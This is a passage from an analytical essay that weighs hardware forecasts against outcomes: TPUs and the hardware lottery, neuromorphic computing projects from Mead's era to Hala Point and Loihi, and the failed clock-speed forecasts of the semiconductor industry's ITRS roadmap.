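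If a column of two cells holds the weights 2 and 4, and the inputs are 3 and 5, then on the first tick the top cell multiplies 3 by 2 and passes 6 down. On the next tick, the lower cell multiplies 5 by 4, adds the 6 and outputs 26, while the top cell works on the next pair of inputs. Each input also moves to the next column to the right, which holds the weights for another output. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so a single input fetched from memory took part in 256 multiplications, which saved a great deal of time and power.

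Special hardware for matrix arithmetic was possible in the 1980s, but few customers did enough of it to justify special hardware, and off-the-shelf processors were improving by about 50% a year. As a result, there was no large market for such hardware until more than thirty years later.

Google could justify a special chip more easily than Symbolics could. Outside experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, and Google reported a gain equal to seven years of Moore's law, or about elevenfold if that means doubling every two years. By the lead formula, an elevenfold speedup stays ahead for about 6 years at the old 50 percent rate and 12 years at 22 percent. Google was also its own customer, so it did not have to persuade anyone to switch, and it controlled the chips' software. It has since reached a seventh generation, so its h is well above zero.

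### The hardware lottery

If researchers favour methods that run well on the available chips, successful chips and successful methods reinforce each other. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are better.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the method for adjusting the weights. But the field took decades to accept the approach, and Hooker blames much of the delay on processors that were bad at matrix multiplication. The special AI machines of the period did not help, because many of them, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, suited logic programming instead. *The Hardware Lottery* warns that the same thing could now happen to neural networks' rivals. Chip designers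 need a use that will last more than three years, so they optimise for methods that already have customers, and unusual methods run comparatively badly. One example is the capsule network, an image-recognition network intended to cope better with rotated objects. Barham and Isard found in 2019 that its operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

*The hardware is the software* (2023) supports Hooker's argument with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose algorithm suited its special-purpose chips. But the general argument is hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks show that hardware puts an unusual idea at a disadvantage, but they may have had other weaknesses. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a similar point about the Transformer,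 the design behind today's language models. GPUs helped it dominate, but that does not prove that any competitor was better.

"Lottery" may also be the wrong word, because a method that does more with the same budget has a real advantage. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that algorithms that fit GPUs well can scale up further and so get better results. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that concentrating on whatever runs well can speed up progress but can also delay ideas that might prove better in the long run.

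Research also shapes hardware. Google, for example, designed the TPU after neural networks had proved useful. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

By the lead formula, a 35-fold advantage is worth roughly eight and a half years of progress in stock processors if they improve by 52 percent a year, or 18 years at 22 percent. Without GPUs, neural networks would still have arrived, though probably later. Researchers could also have used more processors, as Google did in 2012 when it used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. The hardware lottery is therefore better evidence that hardware can delay an idea by a decade or two than that it can stop it permanently.

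The lottery adds a risk that the lead formula leaves out. A special chip loses its value if people stop using the method it was designed for, even if stock hardware never catches up. This risk is greater for narrower designs, and greatest for chips built for a single type of AI model.

### GPUs and custom chips in 2026

GPUs are now the stock hardware of AI, and custom chips such as the TPU have to compete with them. In January 2026, the market research firm TrendForce predicted that custom chips would power nearly 28 percent of the AI servers shipped that year (*Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, 2026) and GPUs 69.7 percent (Circuits Assembly, *AI Server Shipments Seen Rising Over 28% in 2026*). By April, TrendForce had lowered the custom share slightly and put GPUs above 70 percent because Meta's own chip was running late (*Server Market Bulletin*, 2026).

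Those figures count servers, which vary greatly in power. The research group Epoch AI instead converts each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100s. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the total. Nvidia's share was over 60 percent, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data. These shares are approximate because, as Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the conversion uses each chip's peak speed on paper, and real performance can differ.

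Forecasters expect custom chips to overtake GPUs in shipments, but the expected date has slipped. In a review of 2024, TechInsights' *Narrative* projected that custom chips would catch up with GPU shipments by 2026. The research firm Omdia now expects this in 2028, with 10.5 million custom chips to 10.1 million GPUs, according to Yicai's *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* gives the same year but projects more than 15 million custom chips. Omdia still expects GPUs to bring in more revenue until 2032, because each one costs much more.

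## Plans for brain-like computers

The custom chips that compete with GPUs in 2026 also multiply matrices. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons, differ more from GPUs. Since 1990, neuromorphic projects have met many of their goals for size, sometimes late, but few for usefulness.

### How a neuromorphic chip works

A neuron in the brain receives spikes, or brief electrical pulses, from other neurons through connections called synapses. If enough spikes arrive within a short time, it sends out one of its own. The simplest common electronic version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, stores a single number called the potential. At each time step, often a millisecond, the chip updates it:

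new potential = leak factor × old potential + weights of the synapses that just received a spike

If the new potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential returns to zero.

Suppose a neuron has a leak factor of 0.9 per millisecond, a threshold of 1, and two synapses with weights 0.4 and 0.5. A spike at the first synapse raises the potential to 0.4. No spike arrives in the next millisecond, so the potential leaks to 0.36. A millisecond later, a spike at the second synapse brings it to 0.324 + 0.5 = 0.824. A millisecond after that, another spike at the first synapse brings it to 0.742 + 0.4 = 1.142, and the neuron fires. If the same three spikes had arrived 20 milliseconds apart, the potential would never have passed 0.55. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number.

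A neuromorphic chip divides its memory into small blocks and puts each one beside the circuits that use it, so that it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. Each block and its circuits form a core. IBM's TrueNorth has 4,096 cores, each with 256 neurons and about 65,000 synapses. When a neuron fires, the chip sends an address to a core, which looks up the weights at that address. The chip doesn't look up weights for neurons that haven't fired, so it uses much of its power only when neurons fire. It still uses some power through leakage and to update the neurons' potentials.

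The saving depends on how rarely neurons fire. In the earlier example of a layer that takes a million multiplications, if 2 percent of the 1,000 inputs spike in one time step, a spiking version needs only 20,000 additions. But a spiking network often has to run for many steps before its answer is reliable, and after 50 steps it has done a million additions. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication, so some of the saving remains. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, put the brain's average at one spike per neuron every two seconds. They calculate that encoding numbers as firing rates, as many designs do, typically takes 100 times as many spikes and at least 100 times the power.

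TrueNorth computes digitally, whereas Carver Mead's original designs were analog and used the physics of the transistor directly. Currents that flow into the same wire add up without an adding circuit, and a transistor's current can rise exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does.

### The argument from the brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many single processors use. *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (Mead, 1990) used the brain's efficiency to argue for a new kind of hardware. It estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second, so the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. It put the brain's power at a few watts, which means each operation uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. A microprocessor of 1990 used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation, a billion times as much.

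Mead attributed the inefficiency of digital computers to their design rather than to transistors, since the energy needed to switch a transistor would soon be close to what a synapse uses. Charging long wires multiplied the energy used by about 100, and switching some 10,000 transistors for each operation multiplied it by another 10,000. Mead expected digital chips to become only 100 times more efficient before they reached physical limits. A digital machine that performed as many operations per second as the brain would then still need 10 megawatts.

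That forecast was far too pessimistic. Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of almost 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at 700 watts. Five of them would match Mead's count for the brain and draw 3.5 kilowatts, nearly 3,000 times less than his 10 megawatts. Real programs run below the peak, and eight-bit arithmetic is less precise than most arithmetic of 1990. But even at a tenth of the peak speed, Mead's power figure would be almost 300 times too high. GPU designers achieved this partly by using simpler arithmetic and by reusing each number several times once it was on the chip, neither of which requires spikes.

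Estimates of the brain's efficiency, and so of the remaining gap, depend on what counts as an operation. Mead counted one for each pulse at a synapse. Hasler and Marr assumed that a neuron's branches, the dendrites, also do useful computation, and estimated that the brain does about 10²⁰ multiplications and additions a second, 10,000 times Mead's figure. In their paper, the arithmetic for one synapse also varies by a factor of 500, depending on whether the neuron only adds up its inputs or a computer has to simulate its electrical behaviour in detail.

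The brain's use of only 20 watts is proof that matter can be arranged to think on very little power, but not that copying spikes into silicon is the way to do it, because silicon uses energy differently. Hasler and Marr estimate that sending a spike's address across a circuit board takes about 2 nanojoules. If a brain-sized machine sent 10¹² spikes a second this way, it would use 2,000 watts, and one watt would be enough for only 0.05 percent of them. Hasler adds in *Energy Constraints for Building Large-Scale Systems* that most systems built so far have not treated this as a primary constraint.

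### Mead's wafer and DARPA's million neurons

Mead also forecast that within one or two decades a whole silicon wafer would work as a single adaptive analog system, performing about 10¹³ operations a second and giving off only a few hundred milliwatts of heat. Heidelberg University built something close to this, called BrainScaleS, and opened a machine with 20 wafers in 2016, about six years after Mead's two decades had passed. *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting neuromorphic hardware, puts the system's power use at 2.54 milliwatts per neuron. With about 195,000 neurons on each wafer, a wafer uses roughly 500 watts, over a thousand times Mead's figure. Part of the excess is due to speed, since *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* (2026) reports that the design can run up to 100,000 times faster than biology.

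DARPA's SyNAPSE programme of 2008 repeated Mead's argument. According to the programme description, reprinted in *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008), programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex real-world settings. The description called for hardware "scalable to biological levels" and for useful, intelligent machines. HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, aimed for about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, according to Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008). Modha (2012) described the programme's ultimate vision as 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

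IBM had received $53 million by the time it presented its TrueNorth chip in August 2014, according to HPCwire's *Brainy IBM Chip Packs One Million Neuron Punch* (2014). The chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and drew 70 milliwatts while running. Dharmendra Modha, who led the work, announced in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) that the chip met DARPA's target of a million-neuron processor. IBM had committed to 1,024 cores and delivered four times as many. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) claimed that the chip used a hundred times less power than state-of-the-art chips for complex processing, but noted that a brain still had orders of magnitude more synapses.

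A plan that gives only a number of neurons leaves out the synapses, which are harder to supply. Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember* reported that IBM's long-term goal was a shoebox-sized machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that drew about a kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would supply the neurons and draw 700 watts, not counting communication between chips, but they would have only 2.6 trillion synapses. Supplying all 100 trillion would take about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts.

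TrueNorth also lacked plasticity, the ability of synapses to change with experience, even though DARPA had included "Plastic" in the programme's full name, Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. *BrainFreeze* lists TrueNorth as having no plasticity while it runs, so people had to train its networks on other computers first.

### Markram's ten years and the Human Brain Project

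In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his group published a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, almost three million times as many. Nobody had simulated a human brain in that much detail by 2019, and nobody has since.

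Markram's claim was false, although a generous scorer could point to a simulation that IBM ran in 2012, three years after his talk, on Sequoia, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Wong, Preissl and colleagues reported in *10¹⁴* that it had 530 billion neurons, more than a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses, and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. But Markram had promised a biologically detailed model, and the simulation used the simple kind of neuron that TrueNorth uses, with wiring that did not reproduce any person's brain. Sequoia drew about 8 megawatts, so running the simulation in real time with the same efficiency would have needed about 12 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

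Markram later led the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in October 2013 with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its aims and management in 2014. The project then changed its leadership and dropped the simulation of a whole human brain as its central goal. When it ended in September 2023, it had cost about €607 million.

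Its neuromorphic hardware did much better than its simulation. The project set out to build two large machines, the 20-wafer BrainScaleS and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, and both went into service. SpiNNaker is a network of small digital processors that run neuron models as software, and it reached its target of a million processor cores in 2018. Its designers wanted it to run a billion neurons in real time, about 1 percent of the number in a human brain, but the largest network anyone had run on it had 235 million, according to a chart in *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025).

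### Hasler and Marr's roadmap

Hasler and Marr wanted to give neuromorphic engineers the foresight that Moore's law had given chip designers. In their 2013 roadmap, they concluded that a useful machine the size of the human brain "seems technically within our grasp", with chips that would cost about $20 million on a 10-nanometre process. They gave no date for such a machine, so this claim can't be checked against a deadline. They also made several smaller claims that are easier to check.

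Hasler and Marr saw the efficiency of digital multiplication levelling off at a "wall" of about 6 watts for a trillion eight-bit multiply-and-add steps per second. By its specifications, the H100 needs about 0.7 watts for the same work, so within ten years digital chips were about eight times as efficient as the wall would have allowed. The analog circuits in the roadmap would still be more efficient, at about 0.1 watts.

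Another was about memory. Hasler and Marr planned to store each synapse in a single floating-gate transistor, the kind used in flash memory, and thought industry was very likely to make one at 10 nanometres. Flash makers stopped shrinking flat cells at around 15 nanometres and began stacking layers of larger ones instead. Flash memory kept getting denser, but industry did not produce the 10-nanometre transistor that the roadmap relied on.

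The roadmap also specified two chips. A $2 chip with 60,000 neurons would recognise speech in noisy places using one milliwatt, and a $100 chip would give a tablet the computing power of a 2013 supercomputer. The text lists 30 million neurons for the larger chip, but the table beside it lists 3 million. No company has sold a chip that matches either description.

| Claim | Kind | Outcome | Score |
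|---|---|---|---|
| Analog system on a whole wafer by 2000 to 2010 (Mead) | Machine | BrainScaleS, 2016 | Six years late, far more power |
| Digital hardware needs 10 megawatts to match a brain (Mead) | Machine | 3.5 kilowatts on paper | Too high by a factor of almost 3,000 |
| Chip with a million neurons (SyNAPSE) | Machine | TrueNorth, 2014 | Met |
| Useful, intelligent machines (SyNAPSE) | Use | No lasting product from TrueNorth | Missed |
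| Human brain simulated by 2019 (Markram) | Machine | 31,000 rat neurons in 2015 | Missed |
| A million cores and 20 wafers (Human Brain Project) | Machine | 2018 and 2016 | Met |
| Floating-gate transistors at 10 nanometres (Hasler and Marr) | Component | Flat cells stopped near 15 nanometres | Missed |
| Neuromorphic chips in phones and tablets (Hasler and Marr) | Adoption | None that match the description | Not met by 2026 |

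### More neurons, but for what?

Neuron counts have risen quickly, and they make good headlines. The counts below are from Kudithipudi and colleagues.

| System | Year | Neurons in the largest version | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS | 2016 | 3.9 million | About 10 kilowatts |
| TrueNorth, 64 chips | 2018 | 67 million | About 4.5 watts for the chips alone |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 235 million | About 58 kilowatts at full size |
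| Loihi, 768 chips | 2020 | 100 million | Under 500 watts |
| Hala Point, 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | 2024 | 1.15 billion | Up to 2.6 kilowatts |
| SpiNNaker2 | Announced 2024 | 5.2 billion | Not given |

Loihi is Intel's research chip. Intel built Hala Point, a machine about the size of a microwave oven, for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The power figures are not directly comparable, because some cover the chips alone and others cover the whole machine. The SpiNNaker figure is based on an assumed power of about one watt per 18-core chip.

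Hala Point has 128 billion synapses. By Mead's count of 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain, it would take about 7,800 such machines to match that number, and at full power they would draw 20 megawatts. That is twice what Mead expected an ordinary digital computer to need. The machines would draw less when few of their neurons were active, but by this calculation today's neuromorphic hardware is still far from the brain's 20 watts, which was the reason for building it.

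Kudithipudi and colleagues forecast systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, nearly double the largest in their chart. They also concede that neuron counts understate what is distinctive about neuromorphic computing. A neuron count is a claim about the machine, and engineers can meet it by adding chips. It doesn't establish whether anyone has a task that needs those neurons, just as ICOT's inference speed didn't establish whether a fast machine could translate.

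### The same task on a GPU

The most informative tests run the same task on brain-like and conventional hardware. In *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Blouw, Choo and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise a spoken keyword and ran it on five devices. They measured the energy each device used, above its idle level, for one pass through the network (an inference).

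| Device | Energy per inference |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Quadro K4000, a workstation GPU | 29.8 millijoules |
| Intel Xeon, a general-purpose processor | 6.3 millijoules |
| Nvidia Jetson TX1, a GPU for small devices | 5.6 millijoules |
| Movidius, a small neural-network chip | 1.5 millijoules |
| Loihi | 0.27 millijoules |

Loihi used 110 times less energy than the workstation GPU, with about the same accuracy. That ratio overstates Loihi's advantage, because the GPU handled one input at a time, which left most of its circuits idle. Blouw and colleagues also worked for a company that sold neuromorphic software. Movidius is the better comparison because its makers designed it for the same small jobs, and Loihi used about 5.5 times less energy than it did. If conventional chips double their efficiency every 2.6 years, they would erase a lead of that size in a little over six years.

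Conventional hardware did better than neuromorphic machines at simulating brain tissue, a task that might seem ideal for the latter. The usual test is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 spiking neurons and 300 million synapses. Knight and Nowotny (2018) ran it on a single Nvidia V100 GPU at about half real-time speed. This was faster than SpiNNaker, and across several GPUs the energy used was up to 14 times lower.

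Rhodes and colleagues (2020) then reorganised how SpiNNaker divided the work and ran the model in real time, which no other machine had done. SpiNNaker used about as much energy as a GPU. By 2022 Kurth and colleagues had run the same model faster than real time on one server with ordinary processors. SpiNNaker's designers had built it for this job, but it lost its lead in speed within about two years.

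In *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (2021), Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of experiments and reported modest benefits or none for the ordinary layered networks that most AI uses. The large gains came from networks with feedback loops, precise spike timing and little activity, which sometimes cut energy use or response time by a factor of hundreds or more. Some of these networks searched for the best solution to a constrained problem.

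Running language models is the most commercially important task, and the gains there are small so far. Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, replacing its matrix multiplications with simpler operations. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy of a comparable model on a small Nvidia GPU, but called these results preliminary. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the one they adapted.

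### Sensors or data centres

By 2022 much of the field had scaled down its ambitions. *2022 roadmap on neuromorphic computing and engineering* (Christensen, Dittmann and colleagues, 2022) collected the views of dozens of researchers. It described as an important niche the move of control from data centres to the "edge", that is, to devices such as robots, wearables and sensors that process data where they collect it. The Next Platform, a trade publication, found it striking that the contributors rarely mentioned data centres, where people had promoted neuromorphic chips as rivals to GPUs a few years earlier. One contributor, Giacomo Indiveri, wrote that spiking systems had handled only very specific tasks and that nobody had an established method for programming them.

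Starting at the edge makes sense because spikes save a lot of power in a sensor that has little to process while it waits for a rare sound or movement. A data centre collects requests from thousands of users and keeps its chips busy, which removes much of that advantage.

Three years later, Kudithipudi and colleagues argued in *Nature* for scaling up again. They wanted large shared machines that researchers could use remotely, alongside networks of small devices, and suggested uses in scientific computing and optimisation. Steve Furber, who designed SpiNNaker, and Chiara Bartolozzi contributed to both papers, so the change does not simply reflect two rival camps. Kudithipudi and colleagues compared the field to neural networks before AlexNet and expected a similar breakthrough, but said that identifying which features would make neuromorphic systems more efficient than existing AI chips "is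 still a challenge". They named no task on which a large neuromorphic machine already beats a GPU cluster, and conceded that engineers could achieve the same savings without copying biology, so their case for scale is closer to a target than a forecast.

The 2022 roadmap is more convincing about where the chips will sell, but there is reason to be cautious about its market figures. It cites a projection that sales will rise from $0.2 billion in 2025 to $22 billion in 2035, if researchers solve the basic technical problems in the next few years. Sales would have to grow 60 percent a year for ten years. In 1986, forecasters predicted almost the same growth rate for expert systems over only five years, and sales came to less than half the forecast.

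### Products and sales

Few neuromorphic chips have reached customers. A community directory lists TrueNorth as end-of-life, and Intel has made Loihi available mainly to research partners. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud sells machines based on SpiNNaker2. In 2025 Sandia received one and Leipzig University ordered another for drug discovery. Also in 2025, the Dutch firm Innatera launched a spiking microcontroller that can classify sounds using less than a milliwatt. Australian-listed BrainChip, which sells a spiking processor called Akida, reported revenue of only about $0.4 million for 2024. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast of $556.6 million for the whole neuromorphic chip market by 2026.

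Brain-like computers have close to zero market share in data centres. TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that all designs other than GPUs and custom chips would together make up only about 2.5 percent of that year's AI servers.

Any sales figure also depends on the definition of "neuromorphic". Christensen and colleagues note that some people reserve the word for close copies of neurons, while others apply it to circuits that merely multiply a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Google's TPU might count under the looser definition. IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip is harder to classify. It comes from the TrueNorth team and keeps all its memory beside its computing circuits, but it runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. In IBM's measurements on a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a similar process. The team has since built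 a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that runs language models. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave NorthPole out of their chart because neurons are not its basic units. NorthPole's results count in favor of neuromorphic plans to place memory beside computation, but not of plans to use spikes.

### Did the field lack money and a training method?

Supporters can reply that these plans never had a fair test. Georgia Tech's *Neuromorphic Computing "Roadmap" Envisions Analog Path to Simulating Human Brain* quotes Hasler as saying that assembling teams and funding was more of an obstacle than technical barriers were. The roadmap makes the same point, but a few paragraphs later it says the largest hurdle is probably finding efficient computations in neurobiology that engineers can use.

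Evidence supports the complaint about money. BrainScaleS used a 180-nanometre process and SpiNNaker a 130-nanometre one, both already old when the machines opened, because universities could not afford newer ones. The V100 GPU compared with SpiNNaker used a 12-nanometre process. SpiNNaker still matched GPUs on energy in 2020, so its design was probably much more efficient for that task, and it might have used far less energy than they did if it had been built on a modern process.

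Intel's chips did not have this handicap. The first Loihi used a 14-nanometre process and Loihi 2 a newer one, and Intel shared them with well over a hundred research groups. Yet Davies and colleagues found that the chips offered little benefit for ordinary neural networks. AlexNet, the breakthrough for ordinary networks, needed only two GPUs. If spiking networks had a comparable advantage on some important task, a modest grant should have been enough to reveal it, though not to build an industry.

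The lack of a training method was a more serious problem. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a spike is all or nothing. A small change in a weight usually doesn't affect whether the neuron fires, and when it does, the output jumps, so the method gets no useful signal. For years researchers had to set weights by hand, use weaker local learning rules or train networks in the usual way and then convert them to spiking ones.

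That obstacle had largely gone by the end of the 2010s. Esser and colleagues (2016) at IBM adapted backpropagation to TrueNorth and classified images at up to 2,600 frames a second using at most 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best of the time. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) described a general technique, surrogate gradients, which treats the spike as a smooth curve during training. Researchers now train large spiking networks this way, mostly on GPUs. The lack of a training method can therefore explain why TrueNorth had few uses in 2014, but it explains the small sales of the 2020s less well.

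Training spiking networks on GPUs brings back the hardware lottery. A GPU has to simulate these networks step by step, which is slow, so researchers can try fewer ideas and may have missed some good spiking methods. Learning on the chip itself would avoid this problem, and it was a goal of SyNAPSE in 2008. Loihi supports several on-chip learning rules, but none has yet matched backpropagation on the large tasks people buy AI hardware for.

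## The semiconductor industry's roadmap and its forecasts

Hasler and Marr wanted to give neuromorphic engineers the kind of foresight that chip makers already had. The chip makers' roadmap, first American and then international, came out from 1992 to 2016 and gave figures for devices, chips and factories up to fifteen years ahead. Each edition revised the one before, so we can check both the forecasts and whether the revisions improved them. The roadmap's forecasts were good for transistor density but poor for clock speed and voltage.

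### Working groups and red bricks

Twelve working groups with a total of 839 volunteers wrote the 2001 roadmap, according to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001). A little over half of the volunteers worked for chip makers, and most of the rest for equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. Each group covered one field, such as testing or lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The groups published a full edition in odd-numbered years and corrections in even-numbered ones.

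A central committee first drew up overall tables of feature size, transistor count, clock frequency and other values. Each working group then worked out what its field would have to supply. For example, once the tables gave the length of a transistor's gate for some year, the lithography group could calculate how precisely its machines would have to print. If the committee brought a gate length forward by a year, the figures that depended on it moved too. The committee also had a reason to aim high, since the 2001 edition describes the overall tables as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

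The roadmap dated a technology's production to the year when one manufacturer first shipped 10,000 chips a month, provided that a second company started within three months. Few of the other plans in this history had such a clear threshold.

The groups coloured a cell white if manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew of one that could be manufactured. Engineers called a red cell a "red brick". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research. The 1999 edition warned that a "red brick wall" could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition changed that date to 2003.

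Red marked both values that the experts thought the industry would reach eventually, perhaps late, and values they thought it would never reach, because progress would end or engineers would find a way around the problem. Readers therefore could not tell from the table whether the experts believed a red number.

### From doubling to 4 percent a year

The roadmap's most famous failed forecast is for clock speed. Kahng (2013), who for about a decade co-chaired the group responsible for the figures, describes the failure in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*.

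Until 2001 the roadmap assumed that clock speed would double with each generation of chips. Half of that gain came from faster transistors, which switched about 1.4 times as fast in each generation, or 17 percent faster a year. The other half came from doing less work in each clock tick. A processor splits an instruction into steps, and in each step a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates before the next tick. Using more, shorter steps shortens the chain, so the clock can run faster. Designers had cut the chain from about 32 gate delays in the 180-nanometre generation to about 25 in the next.

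That could not continue, because storing the result at the end of each tick takes up to three gate delays, however short the tick is. A tick of 32 delays leaves 29 for useful work, or 91 percent, while a tick of 12 leaves only nine, or 75 percent. In 2001 the design group judged that 12 was about the limit, so in the long run the clock could speed up only as fast as the transistors did.

The group cut its estimate twice more. In 2007 it accepted that buyers would not pay to cool a processor that drew more than about 130 watts, and lowered the growth rate to 8 percent a year. Between 2009 and 2011 the transistor experts found that even their reduced target for switching speed would make chips leak too much current. Kahng therefore put the likely rate from 2013 at 4 percent.

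| Roadmap | Growth in clock speed | Growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | Doubling each generation | 181 times, with a generation every two years |
| 2001 edition | 17% a year | 10.5 times |
| 2007 edition | 8% a year | 3.2 times |
| Outlook for 2013 on | 4% a year | 1.8 times |

If a generation takes three years, the oldest assumption gives a factor of 32 instead of 181. Either way, the gain forecast in the roadmap fell to less than one doubling over about a decade.

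The 2001 tables were even more optimistic than steady growth of 17 percent a year. They forecast that clock speeds would rise from 1.68 GHz in 2001 to 28.75 GHz in 2016, a seventeenfold increase. The forecast speeds grow by 32 percent a year until 2005, while designers were still expected to shorten the chain of gates, and by 17 percent a year after that. The next table compares them with the highest speed of any Intel PC processor up to each date, including the short bursts that newer chips allow.

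| Year | 2001 forecast | Fastest Intel PC chip so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.99 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.05 |
| 2007 | 6.74 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 28.75 GHz | 4.4 GHz | 6.5 |

The forecast for three years ahead was almost exactly right, so anyone who checked it in 2004 would have had good reason to trust the rest of the row. The later figures are too high even when compared with other chips. AMD and IBM sold processors that ran at about 5 GHz, and the forecast for 2016 was nearly six times that.

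A forecaster who in 2004 had predicted no further growth in clock speed would have been only 14 percent too low in 2016. Even the American chip makers' 1994 roadmap did better than the 2001 edition. It forecast just over 2 GHz for 2010, about half the real figure, while the 2001 edition forecast three times the real figure. Clock speeds had risen unusually fast in the late 1990s, and the 2001 edition assumed that part of that boom would continue.

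The last revision, which forecast growth of 4 percent a year, has held up well. The speed of Intel's fastest PC chip grew 4.1 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, when it reached 6.2 GHz. The close match is partly luck, because growth was only 2 percent a year if measured from AMD's 5 GHz chip of 2013. But both results are far closer to 4 percent than to the 17 percent forecast in 2001.

### The voltage behind the clock forecast

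The 2001 tables also show the drop in supply voltage that fast processors would have needed to reach 28.75 GHz, from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016. Intel's desktop processors in 2016 still used around 1.2 volts at full speed, three times as much. The energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage, so each switch took nine times as much energy as the tables implied. If everything else had gone to plan, a chip with the same power budget could have run at a ninth of 28.75 GHz, or 3.2 GHz. This rough calculation leaves out leakage, but the result is close to the speed of the chips manufacturers actually sold.

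Leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling, kept the voltage from falling that far. In the transistor table behind the forecast, which Kahng reproduced, the threshold voltage of a fast transistor falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016. A transistor with such a low threshold barely turns off. In the same table, leakage per micron of transistor width rises a thousandfold.

The tables also depended on people accepting hotter chips. They set the power limit for a fast processor with a heat sink at 190 watts in 2007 and 288 watts in 2016. In 2007, the design group settled on the 130-watt limit instead. The clock forecast therefore relied on forecasts for voltage and cooling that were both too optimistic, so fast clocks were harder to achieve than expected.

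The roadmap's contributors knew about leakage for several years before it changed the clock forecast. The 2001 edition listed leakage among the industry's main challenges and said most of the red cells lay within five years. But the design group did not give a chip's total power as one of its reasons for slowing the clock forecast until 2007.

### Was 8 percent a forecast?

Kahng explains in a footnote that the group chose the 8 percent figure in 2007, when the clock speeds of real products were already visibly levelling off. The group decided against zero growth because it felt that a flat line "would stall device and circuit innovation needed by other semiconductor products". To keep the chip within its power limit, the group then had to add what Kahng calls a "magic" 5 percent yearly reduction in how often the chip's transistors switch.

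So the 8 percent figure was partly a message to other engineers. Transistor designers took their goals from the processor tables, but makers of phones and network equipment needed better transistors too. If the tables had indicated that processors no longer needed faster transistors, research that those other products depended on might have lost its funding. That was a sensible reason to publish the figure, but it makes it a poor guide to how fast processors would run.

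The roadmap describes itself in conflicting ways. The foreword to the 2001 edition opens by saying that the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry". A few pages later, the edition says that its contributors wrote it "in the spirit of a challenge", and that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as certain. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary* (2011) gave forecasters a more useful rule. They could reasonably use the targets as guidelines where engineers already knew how to meet them, but should read the red numbers only as warnings.

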